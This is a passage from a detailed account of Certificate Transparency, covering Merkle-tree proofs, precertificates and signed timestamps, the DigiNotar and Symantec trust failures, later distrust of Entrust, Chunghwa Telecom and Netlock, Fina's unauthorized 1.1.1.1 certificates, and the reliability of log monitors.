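3. Combine 0–1 with 2–3 to get 0–3.
4. Combine 0–3 with 4–7 to get the root.

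If the result equals the signed root, certificate 2 is in the log. The three hashes therefore serve as an inclusion proof. The checker does not have to trust whoever supplied them, because finding false hashes that produce the same root would require breaking the hash function. The checker learns nothing about the other seven certificates beyond these hashes.

A consistency proof shows that a larger log contains a smaller one unchanged. Suppose a monitor saved the root when the log had only entries 0 to 3. That old root is the hash 0–3 in the larger tree. The log supplies a single hash, 4–7, and the monitor combines it with the saved root. If the result equals the new root, the first four entries are still there, unaltered and in order. If the operator had replaced entry 1, the new tree would contain a different hash for 0–3, and no one could find a value for 4–7 that combines with the saved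 root to produce the new one.

The proof is unusually short in this case because four is a power of two, so the old tree is contained intact in the new one. If the monitor had saved the root of a three-entry log, the proof would need four hashes: those of entry 2, entry 3, the pair 0–1 and the group 4–7. The monitor would combine the hashes of 0–1 and entry 2 to reproduce the old root, then use all four to compute the new one.

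Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to an inclusion proof. An inclusion proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. For a billion entries, that is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. The bottom row of hashes alone would total 32 GB for a log of that size, so a phone can check either kind of proof for a log that would be impractical to download.

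### From precertificate to browser

The browser has to receive evidence of logging together with the certificate. Most web servers at the time could send this evidence only inside the certificate, because any other method would have required new server software. The authority's signature covers the whole certificate, so the authority needs the log's evidence before it signs, but the log can record only a signed document. Laurie and colleagues solved this circular dependency with a preliminary signed version of the certificate, called a precertificate.

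1. The authority creates the precertificate, which contains the same information as the planned certificate plus a field called the poison extension. Browsers refuse any certificate with this field, so nobody can use the precertificate on a website. The authority signs it. If the content breaks the rules, this signature already counts as misissuance, even if the authority never signs the final certificate.
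2. The authority sends the precertificate to one or more logs, along with the chain of certificates above it. Each log publishes a list of the roots it accepts, and it rejects anything whose chain does not end at one of them. This keeps out junk and identifies the authority responsible. The log must store the whole chain, so that the authority cannot escape blame by submitting only part of it.
3. The log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), its promise to include the certificate within a fixed time. The SCT gives the log's identity and the time of submission in milliseconds. The log's signature covers that time, the content of the certificate and a hash of the authority's public key.
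4. The authority takes out the poison extension, puts in the SCTs from the logs and signs the final certificate. The website's owner installs it as usual.
5. The log adds the new entry to its tree. The longest time it may take is called the maximum merge delay. The log then signs a new tree head, which states the time, the number of entries and the root hash.
6. When someone visits the site, the browser takes the SCTs out of a copy of the certificate to reconstruct the content that the log signed. It checks each signature with the log's public key, which it already holds. It must reject a certificate that has no valid SCT.

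A website's owner can also submit an existing certificate to a log and have the server send the SCT separately while setting up the connection. This lets older certificates meet the rule without being reissued. Anyone else can submit a certificate too, including a researcher who finds a suspicious one. Logs may not place conditions on reading or sharing their data.

The browser does not contact the log in step 6, so the check causes no noticeable delay and still works if the log is offline or an attacker blocks access to it. A missing SCT is also a clear failure, unlike an unanswered OCSP query, so an attacker who deletes the SCTs only makes the browser refuse the page.

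### A promise in place of a proof

Laurie and Langley's stricter 2011 plan required each certificate to carry a full inclusion proof, so that the browser could confirm that the log had already recorded it. But a dependable log runs on several machines in different places, which must agree on the order of entries before producing a new root. Laurie says that reaching agreement could take hours or even days during an outage, and that certificate authorities would not accept such a wait before issuing each certificate.

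A log can sign an SCT in under a millisecond because the SCT is only a promise to add the certificate, whose position in the log can be assigned later. The log must still store the submission safely in more than one place before returning the SCT, since losing the certificate would break that promise.

The length of the merge delay was a compromise. People who watch for false certificates want it short, because a dishonest log could hide a certificate for that long. Log operators want enough time to repair a fault without breaking the rules. RFC 6962 did not specify a length. In 2014 Laurie expected the delay to be at least several hours and possibly a couple of days.

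The number of SCTs per certificate was also debated. RFC 6962 requires one. With only one, the certificate stops working if browsers drop the log that issued it, and an attacker needs only one dishonest log to keep a false certificate out of public view. Each additional SCT makes the certificate larger and means the authority must wait for another log. In 2014 Google was considering requiring two SCTs for short-lived certificates, rising to five for those valid for more than 39 months. It planned to start enforcement in January 2015 with Extended Validation certificates, for which authorities check the owner's legal identity.

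The browser accepts a promise from the log, so somebody has to check afterward that the log kept it. Laurie and colleagues assign this work to monitors, which read the entries, and auditors, which check that the log's signed statements agree. An auditor can be a separate service or part of a browser or monitor.

| Role in RFC 6962 | Task | If nobody does it properly |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter, usually the certificate authority | Sends certificates to logs and obtains SCTs | Browsers reject the certificate |
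| Log | Returns SCTs, adds entries within the merge delay, signs tree heads | Its own signatures can serve as evidence against it |
| Browser | Refuses certificates without a valid SCT | Attackers can use certificates that no log has recorded |
| Monitor | Fetches every new entry, recomputes the root and looks for suspicious certificates | False certificates remain in the log without anyone noticing |
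| Auditor | Asks for inclusion and consistency proofs | A log can leave out or rewrite entries |

A monitor starts by downloading the whole log and computing the root. If the result matches the root in the signed tree head, the monitor has every entry the root covers. After that it fetches only new entries. A monitor that does not keep a full copy can use consistency proofs to confirm that earlier entries have not changed. One organization can watch the log for many domain owners, and Laurie and Langley expected companies to offer this as a service.

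A browser that audits a log by asking for proof of one certificate reveals to the log which site its user has visited. Laurie and colleagues suggest that browsers ask a trusted auditor instead, or request proofs for a batch of certificates from around the same time.

### What the design guarantees

If browsers enforce the rule and the logs behave correctly, Certificate Transparency guarantees only that every certificate that works in a browser becomes public within the maximum merge delay, and that the authority that signed it cannot have it removed. An attacker can therefore use a false certificate for at most that long before it becomes public.

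Logging does not prevent misissuance. A log checks that a certificate's chain ends at an accepted root, but not whether the domain's owner asked for the certificate. An intruder with access to an authority's keys can therefore issue a certificate that passes this check, so an SCT is not evidence that the owner asked for the certificate. Laurie presents it as an advantage that logs do not judge legitimacy, since a log that makes no decisions about certificates needs no authority over them.

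Logging also does not revoke certificates. When a domain owner finds a false certificate, the authority still has to revoke it, and browsers have to learn of the revocation through revocation lists or OCSP, with the weaknesses of both. The SCT remains valid throughout. Laurie and colleagues leave the response to "existing business mechanisms" and acknowledge that an owner might not check the logs, or that an authority might refuse to revoke. A bank has good reason to watch the logs, but the holder of a wrongly issued chip license would have no such reason, so someone else would have to watch them.

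Laurie argues that the logs add no trusted third party, because anyone can check them and prove misconduct. This is right over time but less true at the moment of connection, when a dishonest log could sign an SCT for a false certificate it never publishes, and the browser would accept the page. Laurie and Langley had already conceded that a log could briefly deceive browsers with a fake inclusion proof. They answered that a log could do this only once, because the fake proof would be evidence of misconduct and browsers would then drop the log. An SCT without a matching entry is the same kind of evidence, but only if somebody keeps the SCT and asks for the inclusion proof.

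A log's operator could also show one history to the victims and another to everyone else, with valid proofs for both. Two signed tree heads that contradict each other prove the fraud, but the people who hold them have to compare them. RFC 6962 left the method for another document. The problem is inherent in such logs, and *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) still lists it as something that a single reader cannot detect from a log's structure alone.

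### How DigiNotar's false certificates would have fared

If these rules had been fully in force in July 2011, with every browser requiring an SCT and Google watching the logs, the intruder who signed the certificate for all of Google's subdomains on July 10 would have had to decide whether to log it.

If the certificate had not been logged, these browsers would have found no SCT and refused the page when the interception began on August 4, even though DigiNotar was in the root store and its OCSP server answered "good". In the real attack, Chrome's built-in list of keys gave Google's sites this protection. Under Certificate Transparency, Skype, Facebook and the Tor network would have had it too, in every browser that enforced the rule. People with older browsers would still have been exposed.

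The intruder could instead have submitted the certificate to a log, which would have accepted it because the chain ended at DigiNotar's genuine root. Browsers would then have shown the false page as secure. But with a merge delay of 24 hours, the certificate would have been public by July 11, 24 days before the mass interception and 48 days before the forum post that exposed it. Google did not use DigiNotar, so it would have recognized the certificate as false at once.

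Google would also have had the whole certificate, including the serial number that DigiNotar could not find in its own records. Google could have demanded revocation and, if DigiNotar delayed, blocked the certificate in Chrome. Other browser makers could have done the same using the public log entry. The log would not have stopped the attack by itself, so they would have had to act within those 24 days.

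A public log would also have made the investigation easier. Fox-IT could give only a minimum number of false certificates because the intruder controlled the servers that held DigiNotar's records. The intruder would not have controlled the log, so DigiNotar could have compared the entries under its name with its office records, and browsers would have rejected any certificate missing from the log. Fox-IT also worried that the intruder had copied old certificates and substituted a new key. An SCT covers the key, so the old SCT would not have been valid for the copy, and the intruder would have had to log the copy as a new certificate.

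Some of the damage would have remained even with public logs. The false certificates carried 53 different names, and the owner of each name would have needed to watch the logs or pay somebody to do so. A false certificate for a small Dutch company could have gone unnoticed in a public log. RFC 6962 covers only certificates for websites, so DigiNotar's qualified certificates for electronic signatures would have been just as doubtful. The Dutch government would still have had good reason to abandon the company, because an intruder had controlled its signing servers for weeks.

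Phasing in the rule would have left another loophole. ImperialViolet proposed to require logging only for certificates issued after a cutoff date, so that older ones could expire. But the authority writes the issue date into the certificate. An intruder on DigiNotar's signing servers could have entered an earlier date, and browsers would not have required an SCT. The loophole would have closed only once every certificate from before the cutoff had expired.

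To keep the certificate from being published at all, the intruder would have needed a dishonest log operator or a stolen log key. How hard that would have been depends on who ran the logs, which Laurie and Langley had not yet decided in 2011. They mentioned one log per authority as an option. If DigiNotar had run its own log in the same Windows domain as its signing servers, and browsers had required only one SCT, the same break-in could have given the intruder both the certificate and the false promise to publish it.

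## Browsers' removal of trust from Symantec and later authorities, 2015 to 2026

Symantec, an American security company, was a far larger authority than DigiNotar. It sold certificates under the brands VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL, and in January 2015 it had issued more than 30% of valid website certificates. Nobody has shown that an intruder reached its signing systems. But by 2017, browser makers had concluded that they could not rely on its checks, and it took them until late 2018 to stop accepting its certificates. Both main investigations began with evidence from public logs.

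### The google.com certificate of September 2015

On September 14, 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand signed an Extended Validation precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. Chrome had required logging for this class of certificate since January, and Google found the precertificate in logs run by Google itself and by DigiCert, another authority. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) announced the discovery four days after the signing, whereas DigiNotar's false Google certificate had gone unnoticed for seven weeks, until a victim complained. Symantec had created the precertificate during an internal test, it was valid for only one day, and Google had no reason to believe that users had been at risk.

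Symantec fired three employees and reported, after a review, that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the domain owners, which included Google and the browser maker Opera. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google's engineers then searched the logs and found more within minutes. Symantec looked again and announced 164 further certificates for 76 domains, plus thousands for domains that nobody had registered. *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident* (Wilson, 2015) gives the number for unregistered domains as 3,073, which Symantec cut to 2,548 a day later. Sleevi's post has 2,458, probably because two digits were swapped.

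Certificates for unregistered domains endanger few people, and industry rules had tolerated some of them until April 2014. The certificates for other companies' domains were more serious. Symantec's quality assurance staff had used old tools that bypassed review, and the staff who should have checked requests skipped steps for colleagues. Symantec maintained that its testing tool had destroyed the private keys, but Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of the company's failings compiled in 2017, says that Symantec employees would have had access to the keys.

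Symantec's lists also included certificates that did not belong on them. Rob Stradling, an engineer at the rival authority Comodo, counted 184 certificates on the list that supposedly had 164. He found several of them in old records of public websites, although Symantec had said that the test certificates never left its laboratories. Symantec answered that those certificates were genuine and properly issued. It had trouble identifying its bad certificates even though, unlike at DigiNotar, no intruder had tampered with its records.

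Most of the test certificates were ordinary types that Chrome did not yet require authorities to log, so the logs were incomplete. Sleevi therefore announced that from June 1, 2016, every certificate Symantec issued would have to support Certificate Transparency, or Google's products might show a warning. No other authority faced that requirement for all its certificates at the time. Google also asked Symantec to explain why it had missed the certificates that Google found, and to undergo an outside security audit. The auditors were to determine, among other things, whether employees could have obtained the private keys and whether anyone could alter Symantec's internal logs.

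### Partners that could issue in Symantec's name

On January 19, 2017, the independent researcher Andrew Ayer reported that he had found about 270 suspicious certificates in another log search. They came from several authorities and had words such as "test" or "example" in the owner's details. Symantec traced 127 of them to its own systems, and all of those to CrossCert, a South Korean partner. *Issue Summary* (2017), Symantec's first breakdown, includes four that named example.com and 21 older ones issued to an organization called "test". Only 31 of the 127 were still valid, and Symantec revoked those the next day.

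CrossCert was a registration authority, a company that checks applicants on behalf of a certificate authority. Before a certificate is issued, these checks must confirm that the applicant controls the domain and, for more expensive certificates, that the named organization exists and has authorized the request. Symantec had handed this work to four companies with local knowledge: CrossCert, Certisign in Brazil, Certsuperior in Mexico and Certisur in Argentina. All four arrangements dated from before 2010, when Symantec bought the business from VeriSign.

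These partners' staff could complete every step in Symantec's system, and once they approved a request, Symantec's software signed the certificate with Symantec's key. Symantec (2017) acknowledged that there was no reliable way to tell from a certificate whether CrossCert or Symantec itself had approved it. A browser maker that lost confidence in CrossCert therefore could not reject only the certificates CrossCert had approved.

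Symantec's software screened the partners' requests. Some checks, such as those for key length and outdated hash functions, could not be overridden. Others halted requests that contained risky words until a person cleared the warning. Symantec's example was www.flatestimate.com, which would trigger a warning because it contains the letters "test". Such false alarms were so common that staff cleared most warnings after a manual check. Partners could clear their own warnings. CrossCert's managers had created a service to help customers with testing and told their staff to override the warnings. According to Mozilla, Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides.

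After the 2015 affair, Symantec retrained its own staff to handle test certificates but gave its partners no further training on them. It relied on the partners' annual audits for assurance that they were doing their checks properly.

### What the audits showed and missed

The audits followed WebTrust, a set of standards that accountants use to examine certificate authorities. One part tests compliance with the Baseline Requirements, the minimum rules that the CA/Browser Forum sets for website certificates. The table combines Mozilla's findings with Symantec's answers.

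| Partner | State of its audits | Symantec's response before 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| CrossCert | A clean report that left out some of the intermediates from which it could issue | Did not notice the gap |
| Certsuperior | Illegible policy document, poorly trained staff, an insecure network and unauthorized people with access to issuance; an unlicensed auditor before 2016 | Ordered repairs within 90 days but did not recheck the certificates already issued |
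| Certisur | No audit against the Baseline Requirements | Took no action |
| Certisign | A letter with contradictory dates, based on outdated criteria | Asked the auditor repeatedly for corrections |

CrossCert's auditor, the Korean office of Ernst & Young, told Symantec that CrossCert had provided the full list of intermediates but had limited the sampling for budgetary reasons. The audit report did not disclose this limit. The auditor examined 25 of the certificates issued during the year, a sample that could easily miss rare abuse. If 1% of a large number of certificates are bad, a random sample of 25 has about a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of containing none of them.

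The audit covered July 2015 to June 2016, and CrossCert had issued all 127 certificates before June 2012 or after June 2016, so even a perfect audit would have missed them. Symantec's *Issue T* offers this timing as a defense, but the timing also shows that the company relied on a control that could lag up to a year behind events. Ayer, by contrast, used the logs to find certificates that CrossCert had issued only weeks earlier.

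Symantec's own auditor, KPMG, received the partners' audit reports, but Symantec later admitted that neither it nor KPMG had noticed that some of the required reports were missing. Mozilla also observed that a bad report on a partner did not lead to a reservation in Symantec's main audit. A browser maker that read only the main audit would therefore not have learned of the bad report.

In a separate program, Symantec let large customers run their own intermediates. One customer, the bank UniCredit, repeatedly issued certificates that broke the rules and never produced an adequate audit. Symantec ordered the bank to stop but left its intermediate in place to give it time to move. Symantec revoked the intermediate only after UniCredit issued another certificate. Symantec had also signed a certificate that linked its own roots to the US government's internal system. This made every certificate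 in that system acceptable to browsers, although parts of the system had no audits. Symantec appears not to have understood this until an outsider pointed it out in February 2016.

Mozilla had also missed warning signs in Symantec's 2015 audits. The audits reported that unauthorized employees had access to certificate issuance and that Symantec had failed to review system logs, but Mozilla raised no objection when it received them. Mozilla therefore said it would be unreasonable to punish Symantec for those findings alone.

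### From 127 certificates to 30,000

The problem grew as Symantec answered questions in January and February 2017. Symantec's investigators found that CrossCert's records of its checks were incomplete. For some certificates, for example, nobody could confirm that CrossCert had made the required telephone calls. Symantec ended the partner program, promised to revalidate about 11,600 active CrossCert certificates, and said it would review about 20,000 more from the other three partners.

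These two groups make up the figure in Google's proposal of March 23, 2017, which said that an initial 127 certificates had "expanded to include at least 30,000". Google described this as an increase in "misissuance", and many readers took it to mean 30,000 false certificates. The next day, Symantec called Google's account "exaggerated and misleading" in a statement that *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google* reproduces. Symantec said that only 127 certificates had been misissued, that no consumer had been harmed, and that Google had singled it out for a problem involving several authorities.

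Google's figure of 30,000 counted active certificates whose identity checks had depended on partners that Symantec had not properly supervised. Symantec was right that no one had found false names in 30,000 certificates, and most probably belonged to the companies they named. Symantec also said that it had found no systematic fault in the work of Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur. But a certificate is supposed to show that somebody checked the owner's identity before signing. If nobody can establish that the check took place, the certificate breaks the Baseline Requirements even when the name is correct. "Misissued" was still a poor word for the whole group, because most individual cases were unproven.

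The dispute over the number of bad certificates affected the remedy. Revoking them would have been enough if there were only 127, but if the partners' checks were unreliable, someone had to repeat them. Symantec agreed to repeat the checks for CrossCert, but for the other partners it planned to review their archived records first and repeat checks only where it found gaps. Mozilla objected that the records might also be unreliable, given the state of the audits.

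Other authorities had also made similar errors. Wilson writes in *DigiCert* that DigiCert searched its own certificates after Symantec's disclosure and found some that broke the rules, all from an intermediate that Verizon operated. Google based its case against Symantec less on the errors themselves than on the years of weak oversight and on Symantec's disclosing the extent of the problem only as outsiders asked about it.

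### Why an overnight cutoff was impossible

Browser makers had dropped DigiNotar within days, but dropping Symantec as quickly would have caused warnings across a large part of the web. Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of all certificate checks in Firefox's usage data, though Google noted that busy sites inflated this figure. If so many sites had failed at once, users would have learned to click past warnings, which would have made real attacks easier. If only one browser had acted, its users would have blamed the browser.

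Some sites also could not easily replace their Symantec certificates. Symantec had acquired several of the oldest authorities, whose roots were present in devices too old to receive new ones. It posted a counterproposal to the thread *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps*, which Gervase Markham of Mozilla had opened in April 2017. In it, Symantec described customers with embedded devices and mobile apps that accepted only its certificates. Replacing those certificates would mean rewriting the software on the devices. Some companies expected to need months or even years to plan a move, because they had no complete record of where they used the certificates.

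Symantec had an obvious interest in making removal look dangerous. Outsiders could not check its account because, according to Symantec, these customers rarely let employees speak in public. One participant in the thread pointed out that a browser's decision affects only that browser. A payment terminal that never runs Chrome could keep using Symantec's old roots indefinitely. Removal was harder for servers that needed a single certificate to work with both old devices and current browsers.

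Browser makers could justify the delay more easily because, unlike at DigiNotar, there was no sign of an attack. They accepted a risk that nobody could measure by keeping Symantec's certificates for another year. The choice would have been much harder if an intruder had broken into an authority of Symantec's size.

### The bargaining over remedies

Google's first plan would have left Symantec in business but made its certificates expire sooner. Each new version of Chrome would lower the maximum lifetime it accepted, from 33 months in Chrome 59 to nine months in Chrome 64. Extended Validation certificates would lose their special display in the address bar for at least a year. Website owners complained that they could not tell from this schedule when their sites would fail. One accused Google of punishing Symantec by hurting its customers, and others answered that customers inevitably share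 the consequences when an authority loses trust.

In its counterproposal of April 26, Symantec offered more audits. According to iTnews' *Symantec slams Google's TLS cert penalty measures*, the company supported shorter certificate lifetimes if they applied to the whole industry. Critics in the Mozilla thread replied that more audits were a weak response to failures that earlier audits had missed.

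Google changed its approach after meeting with Symantec on May 12. *Google Plan for Symantec posted* (Markham, 2017) relayed the new plan to Mozilla's community. An independent authority, rather than Symantec, would check applicants and sign certificates under Symantec's existing roots while Symantec built a new system. That authority had to have been in the relevant root stores for at least two years, and any misissuance would count against both companies. Symantec could collect customers' documents but could not verify them.

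| | Google, March 2017 | Symantec, April 2017 | Google's revised plan, May to July 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing certificates | Rejected in stages according to lifetime | Kept, with outside audits of those most in doubt | Rejected in two groups according to issue date |
| New certificates | Valid for at most nine months | Normal lifetimes, with a new check of the domain after nine months | Normal lifetimes after full validation by the new operator |
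| Extended Validation display | Withdrawn for at least a year | Kept | Kept for certificates that met the new conditions |
| Who validates and signs | Symantec | Symantec, with quarterly audits | An independent authority |

Kathleen Wilson, who ran Mozilla's root program, doubted that an outside operator was needed. She was most concerned about the third parties that had acted for Symantec, and had no particular concern about Symantec's own validation staff. She would have preferred Symantec to hire more people and undergo more audits. Her objection had some force, since Symantec's delegation had failed and the plan required it to delegate more. But the new operator would already be an authority that browsers trusted, and it could lose that trust, whereas browser makers had no direct power over CrossCert.

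The dividing line between the two groups of existing certificates was June 1, 2016, when Symantec had to start logging every certificate it issued. Older certificates would lose trust first because a false one might be known only to its holder, while domain owners could look for newer ones in the logs. Better checking of applicants was not the reason, since CrossCert had issued many of the offending test certificates after that date. Logging thus allowed browser makers to accept some of a distrusted authority's certificates for longer.

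The deadline for the older group of certificates moved repeatedly during the negotiations. In May, Google had proposed to stop trusting them by January 2018, and Mozilla suggested December 1, 2017. Google settled on April 17, 2018, partly because many companies avoid changing their systems around the end of the year. In Markham (2017), *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*, Mozilla considered whether to act earlier on its own. Sites would then have broken in its browser first, and Mozilla's default was to follow Google's date.

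### The sale to DigiCert and the removal in Chrome

Symantec chose DigiCert as the independent operator, then decided to sell it the whole certificate business instead of building a new system. In August 2017 the companies announced the sale for about $950 million in cash and a stake of roughly 30% in DigiCert. DigiNotar had become worthless within weeks of its exposure, but Symantec still had a customer base to sell because browsers removed trust slowly and the plan gave customers a way to stay.

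Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out the schedule for website owners. Owners who needed a certificate under the old roots could get one until December 1, 2017, but would have to replace it before Chrome 70. DigiCert could reuse information that Symantec had validated, but only for certificates that lasted no more than 13 months. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome carried out the plan.

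| Chrome version | Stable release | Symantec certificates that it stopped accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | March 2018 | Those issued from the old system after December 1, 2017 |
| 66 | April 2018 | Those issued before June 1, 2016 |
| 70 | October 2018 | All those remaining from the old system |

Google first enabled the last step for a small percentage of Chrome 70 users and increased the share over several weeks, so that owners of broken sites could notice and repair them. Mozilla had planned the same step for Firefox 63 in October 2018 but postponed it because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used Symantec's certificates. Public notice alone had not made every owner act, even 21 months after Ayer's report and more than a year after Google announced the final dates.

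### Cutting off only new certificates

Another way for root stores to spare an authority's customers is to keep accepting existing certificates and reject only new ones. Mozilla did this in 2016 to the Chinese authority WoSign and its subsidiary StartCom, according to Armasu's *Google To Make Certificate Transparency Mandatory*. The customers still had to find a new supplier, and in April 2017 Richard Wang of WoSign wrote that his company had spent nearly six months helping them replace certificates.

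Mozilla's cutoff depended on the issue date that the authority writes into the certificate, so an authority could evade it by backdating. WoSign had already backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated hash function. Symantec had once backdated a certificate too, although Mozilla did not consider that a breach of its rules. Mozilla's only deterrent was the threat to fully remove any authority caught backdating.

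By 2024, all website certificates were being logged, which gave Chrome a more reliable way to date them. On June 27 of that year, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established North American authority. Chrome would accept an Entrust certificate only if its earliest signed certificate timestamp fell on or before October 31, a deadline that Google later moved to November 11. To evade the deadline, Entrust would have needed a dishonest log operator to backdate a timestamp. Mozilla stopped accepting new Entrust certificates at the end of November.

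Entrust's existing certificates kept working until they expired. Certificates could by then last at most 398 days, compared with more than three years for many of Symantec's, so the old ones would all expire within about 13 months without anyone having to block them. Site owners only had to choose another supplier at their next renewal. Entrust arranged to sell certificates from another authority, SSL.com, and in January 2025 a third authority, Sectigo, took over Entrust's public certificate business.

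Google cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, but did not accuse Entrust of letting in an attacker. In one such failure, in March 2024, Entrust learned that its Extended Validation certificates lacked a required field, but it kept issuing them for a time and at first declined to revoke them. The missing field endangered nobody, but browser makers were concerned that Entrust had put its customers' convenience above rules it had agreed to follow, and might do so again when a revocation was urgent.

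On May 30, 2025, Google announced that Chrome would use the same method against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, rejecting their certificates if the earliest timestamp was later than July 31. It again cited a pattern of compliance failures and broken commitments. Google gave them two months' notice, half of what it had originally given Entrust.

Mozilla now also retires roots because of their keys' age, which implies no fault by the authority. It set April 15, 2025 as the date to stop trusting keys created before 2006 for websites, and April 15, 2026 for keys created in 2006 and 2007. It will normally retire newer keys after 15 years. Regular retirement removes keys that predate current security practices, and it forces authorities and their customers to practice the move to new roots that proved so hard in 2017. An AI chip with a single maker's or issuer's key fixed in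 its hardware could not take part in such a rotation unless its designers had provided a way to replace the key.

Rejecting only certificates issued after a cutoff date is a suitable response to a careless authority. It would do less against an intruder, because false certificates issued before that date would remain valid until someone found them in the logs and blocked them.

### The power of the browser makers

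In all these cases, a few companies decided whether an authority could stay in business, and no independent body heard appeals. By contrast, DigiNotar's receiver could challenge the Dutch regulator's decision in court. Google invited public comments on its Symantec plan under a procedure Chrome's developers normally use for technical changes, but skipped the final formal approval and treated the matter as a product decision. According to Google, Apple and Microsoft did not discuss such changes publicly before making them.

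Google also had its own interests in the matter. In January 2017, a week after Ayer's report, it announced a certificate authority, Google Trust Services, which now issues free certificates to outsiders. Google's websites at the time used an intermediate under Symantec's GeoTrust root. Chrome exempted that intermediate and Apple's from the removal, on the ground that independent organizations ran them and had them audited. The distinction was reasonable, because Symantec's staff and partners had no part in issuing those certificates, but Google was still granting an exception that covered its own websites.

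There is little evidence that Google was trying to eliminate a competitor. Mozilla, which had no certificate business to protect, also decided to remove trust from Symantec, based on its own list of incidents. Symantec confirmed the facts on that list, and Mozilla dropped two accusations for lack of evidence. Mozilla also wanted the older certificates gone months earlier than Google did. Symantec's customers could move to any accepted authority, and DigiCert was the largest direct beneficiary.

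The objection is stronger when it concerns unequal treatment. Because Symantec was large, it got months of negotiation, a revised plan and a business it could still sell. Smaller authorities had much less to bargain with. A site owner who had been a StartCom customer complained in Google's thread that he had lost his source of cheap certificates when StartCom was removed. Mozilla's hesitation over the date also shows how much depended on the most widely used browser, since any other browser that moved first risked losing users.

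Browser makers are qualified to judge certificate authorities in one respect, because their own users bear the risk of a false certificate. Authorities get their income from website owners, who want certificates quickly and without interruption, and they pay their own auditors. In the Symantec case, outsiders found the errors without needing permission from any of these parties, because the certificates were in public logs. The logs also let Symantec, Mozilla and anyone else check the certificates on which Google based its case, though they gave Google no power to impose a penalty.

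## How public certificate logs have performed, 2018 to 2026

In April 2018, Chrome extended its logging rule from Extended Validation certificates to ordinary website certificates, according to DigiCert's customer guidance. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) reports that Safari, Firefox, Edge and Brave now enforce similar rules. A certificate must come with signed certificate timestamps (SCTs), which are logs' promises to publish it, from more than one log. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two SCTs for certificates valid for up to 180 days and three for those valid for longer. At least two of the logs must have different operators.

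Outsiders therefore have an almost complete record of the certificates that work in browsers. The record protects a website only if somebody reads it and the logs show every reader the same entries.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, a network company, runs a free service at the IP address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Devices that encrypt these lookups often connect to the service using only its IP address, so its certificate has to contain that address. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina signed twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. An attacker with one of these certificates, its private key and control of a victim's connection could have posed as the service and read the victim's lookups or answered them falsely.

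Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone misused the certificates. Fina, which issued them, said its staff had entered the wrong address while testing the system that issues real certificates. The certificates do look like tests, since at least one names a fictional company, TEST D.D., and most of the other domain names in them are unregistered. Fina also said it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare cannot check this, just as outsiders could not check a similar assurance from Symantec in 2015.

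Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within 35 minutes of signing them, but the other seven remained valid for between 9 and 102 days. On November 6, 2024, it revoked three within five minutes of each other, so somebody there had probably noticed the earlier errors, but it then signed six more.

Fina had submitted the certificates to public logs, where anyone could see them, but the earliest public mention in Cloudflare's timeline is a post on the forum Hacker News on September 1, 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued. Two people then sent reports through Cloudflare's program for reporting security flaws, and staff misjudged both. On September 3, Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, reported three still-valid certificates to a Mozilla mailing list. Cloudflare's engineers picked up a mailing-list report the same day. Microsoft blocked the certificates within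 eleven hours of that report, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

Few companies are better placed to watch the logs than Cloudflare, which operates some of them and runs a monitor that alerts customers to new certificates for their domains. It blames three faults in its own monitoring. First, its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses. Second, its many names had so many legitimate new certificates that staff could not review every alert by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Third, it had left alerts off for some of its domains because they were so noisy.

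By default, the certificates endangered only software that relied on Microsoft's root store or on a European Union list of trusted providers. Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not include Fina's root. Cloudflare acknowledges that, for the exposed software, the discovery depended on luck. Unlike browsers, most programs that make encrypted address lookups do not require SCTs. If Fina had kept the certificates out of the logs, those programs would still have accepted them, and Cloudflare would have had no public record to find.

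Once people started looking, they found more faulty Fina certificates within about a day. One named the IP address 2.2.2.2, which belongs to Oracle. Others named addresses that any organization may use on its internal network, or contained domain names with spaces. The logs had limited how long Fina's errors could stay secret, but they could not make anyone act once the errors were public.

### What monitors miss

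Most website owners do not read the logs. Anyone monitoring them has to fetch every new entry, and the logs gained about 6 million records a day in 2018 and 15 million in 2022, as Sun, Lin and colleagues report in *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (2024). *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) had already described how this burden was pushing owners toward services that watch the logs and email them when a new certificate appears. Owners then depend on the service, and Certificate Transparency has no mechanism for checking the service's work. *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency systems, notes that a fraudulent certificate can therefore go unnoticed in a log.

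Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested five monitoring services with about 3 million certificates from 88 logs. Sun and colleagues, who cite this work, report that no service returned every certificate for all 6,000 domains in the sample. The results omitted between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates.

Those percentages probably overstate the danger. Kimura asked about the study in *Reliability of Monitors* (2023), a thread on Chrome's policy forum, and Andrew Ayer replied. Ayer, whose log search had exposed CrossCert's test certificates in 2017, runs Cert Spotter, one of the five services. He wrote that the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page results. He also wrote that they had counted as missing both certificates that browsers would have rejected anyway and precertificates that Cert Spotter had left out because it listed the final certificate instead. According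 to Ayer, they could not produce a single missing certificate that met the browsers' logging rules. He has a business to defend, but his objections are specific enough to check. They apply only to Cert Spotter, however, and not to the other four services. Another participant, Matt Palmer, thought that customers should rely on their contracts with a monitor for protection.

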